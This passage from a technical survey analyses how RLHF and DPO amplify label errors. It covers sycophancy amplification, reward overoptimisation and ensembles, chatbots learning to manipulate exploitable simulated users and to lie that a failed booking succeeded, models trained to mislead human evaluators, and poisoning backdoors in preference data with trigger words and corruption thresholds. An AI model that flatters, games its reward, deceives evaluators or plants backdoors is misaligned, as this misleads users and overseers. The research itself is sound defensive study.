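Optimisation strengthens whatever raters favour on balance. If they favour correction by the same ratio, optimisation nearly eliminates the false endorsements, while imitation leaves most of them in place.

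Random label flips weaken this effect in both directions. If a fault randomly flips 20% of the labels, the 62% preference shrinks to 57%. At a pressure of 4, endorsement then rises to 44% instead of 64% when raters favour it, and falls to 7% instead of 3% when they favour correction.

DPO has the same ideal optimum as RLHF, so with these labels it would also end at 64%. Removing the separate reward model would not prevent the magnification, because it comes from the objective that the two methods share. Repeated imitation can also magnify the error. Eight rounds of sampling two responses, labelling them and copying the winners would raise endorsement from 20% to 62%.

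### Which behaviours grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this calculation to any behaviour and any pattern of rewards. (Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) Let g be 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. An average under the optimised policy is an average under the base policy with each response weighted by exp(r/β)/Z(x), so

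rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance over the base policy's responses. It is positive if responses that show the behaviour tend to have higher weights. Shapira and colleagues write β for the optimisation pressure itself, so the exponent in their version is βr.

If p is the rate before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for responses with and without the behaviour, the change equals

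p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost never endorses the belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is largely immune, but this holds only at moderate pressure. With the example's margin of 0.49, an endorsement rate of 0.1% rises to 0.7% at a pressure of 4 and to 12% at a pressure of 10.

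At low pressure, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so its direction depends only on which group of responses has the higher average reward. At high pressure, the few best-scoring responses matter most, and the direction can reverse. For example, if every endorsement scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3, an endorsement rate that starts at 20% rises to 36% at a pressure of 1, then falls to 27% at 2 and 6% at 3. Similarly, a few exceptionally high-scoring flattering responses can undo a reward model's average preference for corrections.

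Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average reward back to the labels. With unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average log odds that raters favour the endorsement in mixed pairs, which contain one endorsement and one correction. Pairs of two endorsements or two corrections don't affect it. The gap can be negative even when raters favour endorsements in most mixed pairs. If 90% of endorsements beat a correction 60% of the time and the other 10% beat one only 1% of the time, endorsements win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average reward is 0.09 lower. When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average log odds can also have the opposite sign to the gap.

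Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the error should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

### Agreement in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

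The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and agreeing responses could have scored higher because they sounded more encouraging or less hesitant. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so the 30–40% is an uncertain estimate of how often reward models favour agreement itself.

The scores predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. Shapira and colleagues tested this using best-of-N selection with a different language model. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it, although the reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

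Best-of-N selection can magnify even a tiny bias because it uses only the order of the scores. If every endorsement outscores every correction by any margin, and 20% of responses are endorsements, the best of 16 responses is an endorsement 97% of the time. In practice, differences in quality within each group make the effect smaller. Randomly flipped labels remove the benefit of best-of-N selection but don't consistently favour one kind of response.

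### Overoptimisation

A reward model can also mislead a policy when all its labels are correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated this by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each one and tracked the gold score.

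The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. This pattern is called overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fitted the gold scores closely:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

The base policy's score is zero, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the responses are worse than the base policy's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

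Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but it reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

Overoptimisation shows that the reward models' errors were not simply independent noise. Suppose a response's learned score is its true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. The expected true score is then

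learned score × (variance of true score) / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent improvement is real. The true score rises more slowly than the learned one but never falls. For it to fall, the noise must have extreme values or the errors must depend on the content of the response. Since the labels contained no mistakes, these errors must have come from the reward models' limited size and data, or from responses unlike those in their training pairs. An intermediate model can therefore add systematic errors of its own.

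DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models, and models held closer to the base policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

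### How far the labels can support optimisation

Developers can limit overoptimisation by stopping early, but the right moment depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple case in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy, the average improvement in true quality is at most

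σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 · log n) above the average. More optimisation cannot make up for too few labels, so K should grow only as fast as the logarithm of M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range.

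The trend persisted when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. The chance of an error depended on how close the two gold scores were, so most errors were in pairs with similar scores. None of the errors favoured a particular feature. More labels can average out errors of this kind, but not a consistent preference for endorsement.

### Why a low average error is not enough

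Tests of reward models usually average over responses like those in the training data, but optimisation changes which responses the policy gives. Suppose the base policy gives one kind of bad response once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores it 10 points above every other response but makes no other mistakes. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the reward model can be 99.8% accurate. But even at a pressure of 1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the bad response by about 22,000, and the policy gives it 96% of the time. At a pressure of 10, an error of one point would have the same effect.

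A policy's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best available policy. In this example, the reward model's average error is about 0.01 points, but the regret of a policy optimised against it is close to the full difference in quality between a good response and the bad one.

The optimised policy's KL divergence from the base policy is about 6.4, similar to that from choosing the best of 1,700 responses. Researchers often let policies diverge further in experiments, so a KL penalty may not rule out such a policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that many methods which penalise divergence from the base policy remain vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It slowed the policy's movement away from the base policy but did not improve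 the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

A perfectly accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes experiments on UltraFeedback with Pythia-2.8B as the policy. One reward model ranked every response correctly but gave them all similar scores. The policy trained against it did worse than policies trained against less accurate reward models whose scores were further apart. Random label noise also shrinks the gaps between scores, so it could slow training in the same way unless the algorithm rescales rewards.

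### Reward ensembles

If separate reward models make different mistakes, comparing their scores may reveal which rewards to distrust. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways. One took the average, and another took the lowest score. A third subtracted a penalty from the average that grew with the disagreement between the models:

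average score − λ · (variance of the five scores)

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the true scores and the labels. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million.

In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final true score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Using the lowest score in the ensemble, or penalising disagreement between its models, prevented overoptimisation in both cases. Using the average score worked with clean labels but not with noisy labels, because one reward model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average.

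In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas training against a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final true score. The cautious methods still helped when the reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

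These benefits depend on the reward models making different mistakes. In the example with raters who favour endorsement 62 to 38, all five models would learn a margin of about 0.49 for endorsement. Averaging their scores or taking the lowest would preserve that margin, and there would be no disagreement to penalise. The policy would still endorse the false belief 64% of the time.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) similarly reports that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Later designs try to make the members more varied or reduce the computation needed to run them. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles with separate low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the network) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that shared everything except the output layer. Such variety helps with mistakes that arise during training, but not with a bias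 that all the raters share.

### A small share of exploitable users

An error can grow even if most feedback opposes it, because the exact solution applies to each prompt separately. Suppose 2% of users prefer having their false beliefs endorsed to having them corrected, by 62 to 38, the other 98% prefer correction by the same ratio, and users' messages reveal which group they belong to. If the policy initially endorses false beliefs for 20% of users in each group, training at a pressure of 4 raises that rate to 64% in the small group and lowers it to 3% in the large one. The overall rate falls to about 5%, so someone who looked only at the average would think that training had worked.

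Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this kind of targeting in experiments with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been safety-trained. Other language models simulated the users and rated its responses thumbs up or down. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from individual ratings rather than pairs, and repeated the process on new conversations.

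In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as using drugs. Some users, whose background details suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on telling the chatbot that these users were gullible. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters when all users were exploitable.

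Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the targeting. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. Adding ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

Before training, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it classified as harmful. This often helped but could encourage subtler manipulation. In a booking task where the booking tool failed, the chatbot had learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

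The experiments used no separate reward model, so they cannot show whether one would have reduced or magnified the problem. A reward model given the same conversation could learn the same distinction between users. Paid annotators offer some protection because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its response, but it can still learn tactics that work on annotators in general. For ethical and practical reasons, Williams and colleagues did not test real users, who may be harder to exploit than simulated ones.

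### Training that makes evaluators less accurate

When people can judge a response only by how convincing it looks, optimisation may make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs.

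Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which was similar to how their evaluators tended to check programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge responses from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

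Evaluators approved more of the model's responses after training, but hardly any more of the responses were correct. The table below gives percentages before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
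| Reading, general reward model | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%, so evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained with one of the reward models. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on programs after the model's training than before (558 seconds compared with 540).

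The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correct answers instead, the resulting errors misled people far less often, so flaws in the training reward were a major cause of the problem. The study did not include DPO, so it can't show whether a separate reward model magnified the error more than direct training would have. The problem might be less severe if evaluators had more time.

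When developers collect new labels after each round of training, the new labels will contain more errors if the policy's mistakes have become harder to spot, and those errors will favour the features that made the mistakes convincing. The flip rate from the first round would then underestimate the error rate in later ones.

### The reversed reward of 2019

Two of OpenAI's own accounts show systematic errors growing in real training runs. In the first, the company used human preferences to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told raters to give very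 low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The labels were sound, but a single error after labelling had the same effect as reversing all of them, and the raters' clearest judgements caused the worst behaviour. The outcome resembles the exact solution with −r in place of r, in which the policy still writes like the base policy but favours the outputs that the reward model scores lowest.

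The same project also produced a more ordinary systematic error. OpenAI had asked raters only to ensure that summaries were accurate, and the raters preferred sentences copied from the original text. The models learned to copy, as *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains.

### The GPT-4o update of 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

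The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when the person rating a response also wrote the prompt, as these users did.

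A small change in the weight of a reward signal can have a large effect on a model's final behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.5 points above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1 point above correction. With 70% of the weight on the main signal and 30% on user ratings, correction scores 0.05 points higher overall. With 60% and 40%, agreement scores 0.1 points higher. At an optimisation pressure of 10, a base policy that agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time would end at 13% with the first weighting and 40% with the second. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or a test that isolates the new signal, so its explanation of the cause remains its own interpretation.

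OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had entered the reward, so it was likely to share their bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

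## Deliberate corruption of preference data

A dishonest annotator can do more damage than a careless one with fewer wrong labels, by placing them where no honest label contradicts them. Suppose one annotator favours the harmful response whenever a prompt contains a certain code word, and nobody else uses that word. If such pairs make up 0.5% of the dataset, the overall flip rate hardly rises, but every label on a prompt with the code word is wrong. Averaging over similar pairs cannot correct the error, because the most similar pairs all share it. The error is also easy for a language model to represent, since it depends on a single word.

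A model that learns this pattern has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until someone uses the code word.

### Backdoors in reward models

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested how many corrupted labels it takes to plant a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr used the roughly 42,500 HH-RLHF pairs that annotators judged for harmlessness, and trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the less harmful response scored higher.

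| Corrupted pairs | 7B, with code word | 7B, without | 13B, with code word | 13B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 74.5 | 45.1 | 75.0 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 74.6 | 42.0 | 75.8 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 74.1 | 29.5 | 76.4 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 74.0 | 31.4 | 76.0 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 74.4 | 28.7 | 77.0 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 74.1 | 28.4 | 75.2 |

Corrupting 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, reduced average accuracy on prompts with the code word from 75% to 44%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a standard test would not have detected the backdoor.

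When 0.5% of the pairs were corrupted, the reversal was still partial, and the smaller model favoured the harmful response in 57.5% of pairs with the code word. At 5%, it did so in 71.8%, almost as reliably as it favoured the harmless response in ordinary pairs. As the share of corrupted pairs grew, the code word came to reverse the reward margin most strongly in the pairs that a model judged most confidently without it.

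### From the reward model to the policy

The reward model filtered out very little of the corruption, but the policy was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained policies of both sizes against the 7-billion-parameter reward models and compared their responses to 224 test prompts with and without the code word. They scored the harmfulness of the responses using a reward model trained on the original labels. The backdoor appeared in both policies when 5% of the pairs were corrupted, and it was stronger at 10%. It did not appear at 4%, though the reward model already got about 70% of pairs with the code word wrong.

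They attribute this to the annotator's loss of control after the first stage. An attacker can supply the text that a model copies in imitation, but in RLHF the policy writes new responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker cannot label them. A policy that nearly always refuses harmful requests will rarely produce a response that the corrupted reward model would score highly. Corrupting more pairs puts the code word in more of the reinforcement learning prompts, which gives the policy more chances to produce such a response.

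Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists corruption because it has to tolerate ordinary disagreement between annotators. This explanation is less convincing, because the reward models were trained on the same inconsistent labels yet were easy to corrupt.

A policy that exactly solved the KL-penalised objective would not show this resistance. The exact solution is determined separately for each prompt, so the policy's behaviour on prompts with the code word would depend only on the scores for those prompts, however rare they were. The resistance therefore probably comes from training that stops short of the optimum, and longer training should weaken it. When Rando and Tramèr trained the policy for two passes through the prompts instead of one, corrupting 3% of the pairs was enough.

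That backdoor was weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5%, although the policy was exposed to the code word more often (about 2,550 times compared with 2,130). The backdoor's strength therefore seems to depend on how strongly the reward model is reversed, as well as on how often the policy is exposed to the code word. Corrupting only prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but the effect was mostly limited to that topic.

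Once a backdoor took hold, RLHF magnified it relative to imitation, although RLHF resisted corruption at lower rates. Models trained only by imitation on data with 5% or 10% corruption did not behave harmfully on new prompts that contained the code word, but the RLHF policies did, even on topics that the corrupted examples had not covered.

The 5% threshold depends on the set-up. Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts for the reward model and the policy. With separate prompts, the policy might never encounter the code word during reinforcement learning, so it would be less likely to learn the backdoor. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels. But their attacker was limited, because the responses in HH-RLHF came from other models and the attacker could not adapt to the model under training.

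### The same corruption in DPO

Testing whether the separate reward model protects the policy requires training another policy directly on the same labels. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this with DPO on the same dataset in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*. They report that corrupting 0.5% of the pairs was enough to produce harmful behaviour, compared with 4% or more for RLHF. On these figures, DPO looks about eight times as easy to corrupt.

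The comparison is misleading because the 0.5% figure came from pairs selected for their influence on the model, while the RLHF figure came from pairs chosen at random. Selecting the influential pairs required a copy of the model trained on clean labels, which an ordinary annotator would not have. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested random pairs. The table shows how much more harmful the responses became when the code word was present, as measured by a clean reward model. Each cell gives the result after two passes through the data, followed by the result after five.

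| Model and corrupted pairs | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, random | −0.20 / 0.08 | −0.04 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 3.02 | 2.12 / 4.26 |
| Llama 2 7B, selected | 0.78 / 2.46 | 1.32 / 2.95 | 5.42 / 5.55 | 4.93 / 5.80 |
| Mistral 7B, random | 0.35 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.58 | 1.63 / 3.01 | 1.57 / 3.57 |
| Mistral 7B, selected | 0.29 / 1.62 | 3.59 / 4.57 | 5.69 / 6.22 | 6.65 / 6.85 |
| Gemma 7B, random | 0.23 / −0.12 | −0.40 / 1.80 | 4.72 / 5.25 | 5.90 / 6.27 |
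| Gemma 7B, selected | 2.65 / 2.49 | 5.33 / 5.00 | 6.01 / 5.98 | 6.11 / 7.23 |

Corrupting 0.5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on any of the models when the pairs were chosen at random. With selected pairs, the same percentage had its full effect on Gemma after two training passes, but Llama 2 and Mistral needed longer training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). With selected pairs, the average rating was 2.09 after two passes, close to the 1.99 with random pairs, and rose to 3.42 after five.

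Rando and Tramèr's main experiment used one pass for the reward model and one for the policy, so the closest match to it is Llama 2 7B with random pairs and two passes. There, the DPO model changed little at 4% corruption and clearly at 5%, which is about where the RLHF policy changed. Gemma was already strongly affected at 4%. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested nothing between 1% and 4%, so the threshold for random pairs could be well below the 4–5% they report. On this evidence, the base model matters at least as much as the choice between RLHF and DPO.

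They also ran both methods themselves, corrupting 10% of pairs at random and using a β of 0.1 for both, and found similar results. This is fairer than comparing results from two papers. But both methods fail well below 10% corruption, so the test could have missed a difference in their thresholds.

RLHF may still resist selected corruption better than DPO. Selecting which pairs to corrupt made Rando and Tramèr's attack slightly weaker at 0.5% corruption, where the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy with the code word was 49.1%, compared with 42.5% for random pairs. At 3%, selection made the attack stronger, with an accuracy of 29.0% compared with 38.2%. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages of learning make efficient attacks harder. But they selected pairs for their effect on DPO and left the search for an equally effective selection against RLHF to future work,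 so the difference could reflect how well each attack suited its target.

An attacker also has to select pairs to suit the particular model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who could study only a different model would therefore sometimes lose much of the advantage of selecting pairs.

DPO was easier to corrupt with a weaker KL penalty or more passes through the data. Both changes let the policy move further from the base policy, so developers who train harder to get more out of honest labels also increase the effect of corrupted ones.

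### Corruption without a code word

Without a code word, corrupted labels apply to the same kinds of prompt as honest labels, which counteract them, and an attacker needs to corrupt far more labels. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, corrupting a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%. Even random corruption with a code word was much more effective than selected corruption without one.

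Labels flipped at random half the time contain no information about safety, so the 50% figure does not mean the model learned to prefer harm. Since Pathmanathan and colleagues compared it with a model trained on clean labels, at least some of the difference may come from the loss of safety training.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can reverse the preference in a small group of pairs, even when most labels in the dataset are honest. If the attacker uses a code word, they supply every label for the pairs that contain it. A reward model has no advantage over DPO on those pairs, because neither method has any honest labels there to learn the right answer from.

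### Errors that more labels cannot remove

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show why RLHF and DPO might react alike. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and, for DPO, that the policy is log-linear. Both methods then have to solve the same problem, which is to estimate the weights θ in

P(A beats B) = σ(θ · x)

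where x is the difference between the features of A and B. In RLHF, θ contains the weights of the reward. In DPO, it contains β times the difference between the weights of the best policy and those of the base policy. A corrupted label enters the same equation in both cases.

Suppose an attacker can inspect the dataset and change up to a share α of its labels. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the error in the estimated weights is at most

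C · (√α + √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)) / γ

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the bound fails and C is a constant. The error is measured over the feature differences in the data. γ shrinks as the largest possible reward margin grows.

The second term shrinks as developers collect more labels, but the first does not if the attacker controls the same share of them. With α at 4%, √α is 0.2. With 1,000 features, the second term also falls to about 0.2 at 25,000 pairs, ignoring the logarithm. Collecting more pairs could then at most halve the bound. If the data cover every direction in the space of features well, the first term is proportional to α instead of √α, but still does not disappear.

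If labels are instead flipped at random at a known rate ε, the learner can correct for the flips by rescaling the labels. This multiplies the second term by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 at a flip rate of 20%. More data can remove the remaining error.

Correcting for random noise can increase the damage from deliberate corruption. Zhou and colleagues consider systems that randomly flip some labels to protect annotators' privacy and then correct for the flips. If an attacker corrupts labels after the flips, the correction rescales the corrupted labels too, and the bound on the damage grows by the same factor of 1.67. If the attacker acts first, the flips dilute the effect of the corrupted labels and the correction only restores it, so the damage does not grow. The order also made a difference in their experiments with GPT-2 Large.

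RLHF has one theoretical advantage over DPO, but only when it uses pessimism, as in the version that Zhou and colleagues analyse. Pessimism means considering every reward function consistent with the data and choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable one. The guarantee for this version requires the preference pairs to cover the kinds of response that a good policy would give. DPO's guarantee requires them to cover the responses of every policy it could learn, which is a much stronger condition. Ordinary RLHF does not use pessimism, so having a separate reward model is not enough to give it this advantage.

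*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on the reward lost by a pipeline designed to resist corruption. The simplest version of the pipeline fits the reward model without the worst-fitting share of pairs, then trains the policy with a method that tolerates corrupted data. The limits hold even if an attacker alters the responses as well as the labels. The table shows how these limits depend on the share of corrupted pairs, α, and how much they fall if α drops from 5% to 0.5%.

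| How well the data cover possible behaviour | Growth of the limit | Limit after a tenfold drop in α |
|---|---|---|
| All directions covered | Almost proportional to α | Slightly above 10% of the original |
| Stronger partial coverage | √α | 32% |
| Weaker partial coverage | α to the power ¼, when α is small | 56% |

With weak coverage, removing nine in ten corrupted pairs would reduce the guaranteed upper limit on losses by less than half. Actual losses could be much smaller than this limit. The guarantee also depends on methods that ordinary RLHF does not use.

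### The number of labels an attacker needs

An attacker who wants one particular policy, rather than general damage, faces further obstacles. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset. For a log-linear policy trained with DPO, they prove that

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where g is the gradient of the DPO loss on clean labels, measured at the policy the attacker wants. The gradient has to be zero where training ends, so the flips must cancel g, and each flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If ‖g‖ is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips.

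Even many flips may not produce the policy the attacker wants, because the attacker can only flip labels on pairs already in the dataset, and the combined effect of those flips may not move training toward that policy. Deciding whether a given policy can be reached this way is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

A lower β need not increase the number of flips an attack requires, though the formula might suggest it does, because every pair's gradient contains β as a factor and so g also depends on β. The formula therefore need not contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, in which the number of corrupted pairs was fixed and a lower β let the policy move further in response to them.

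The same three researchers tested much heavier corruption in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels. When they flipped the labels of the most influential pairs, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO and 0.018 with a defence that left out those pairs.

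The same defence helped much less against flips aimed at a particular policy. It lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when the versions with and without it both had a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The defence's guarantee holds only if developers do not underestimate the number of flips, and when few labels are corrupted, discarding honest pairs can do more harm than the attack. The main experiments used simple policies built on fixed text features, so they do not show how well the defence would work for a full language model.

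*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) reaches a conclusion more favourable to DPO. Its attacker adds new preference pairs instead of flipping existing labels. The paper proves that an attack on DPO needs at least some multiple of the pairs needed against RLHF, and that this multiple grows as the attacker's target moves further from the base policy. DPO therefore tends to stay closer to the base policy than RLHF when the target is distant.

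This result depends on a penalty that the usual DPO loss does not contain. Nika and colleagues add (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ and θ₀ are the weights of the policy and the base policy. Their lower limit on the number of pairs needed against DPO is roughly

3.6 · λ · D² − N

where D is the distance between the weights of the target and those of the base policy, and N is the number of honest pairs. Without the penalty, λ is zero and the limit is meaningless.

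The limit is also uninformative for most large datasets. With λ equal to 1 and the 42,500 pairs in the backdoor experiments, the limit is above zero only if D exceeds about 109, whereas a distance of 1 can already change the log odds between two responses by as much as 2. A positive limit would show that DPO is harder to corrupt than RLHF only if the multiple exceeded one. Nika and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, which used corrupted labels in a large existing dataset and no such penalty.

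### When honest data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding honest data can make an attack stronger. They fine-tuned small language models by imitation, without preference labels. Most of the results above describe corruption as a share of the dataset, which implies that adding honest data makes an attack weaker.

In one experiment, a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird, and the demonstration gave a name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B answered unrelated questions from Michael as a 19th-century person would 8.1% of the time. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 examples in which other users asked for a bird's name and received one still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

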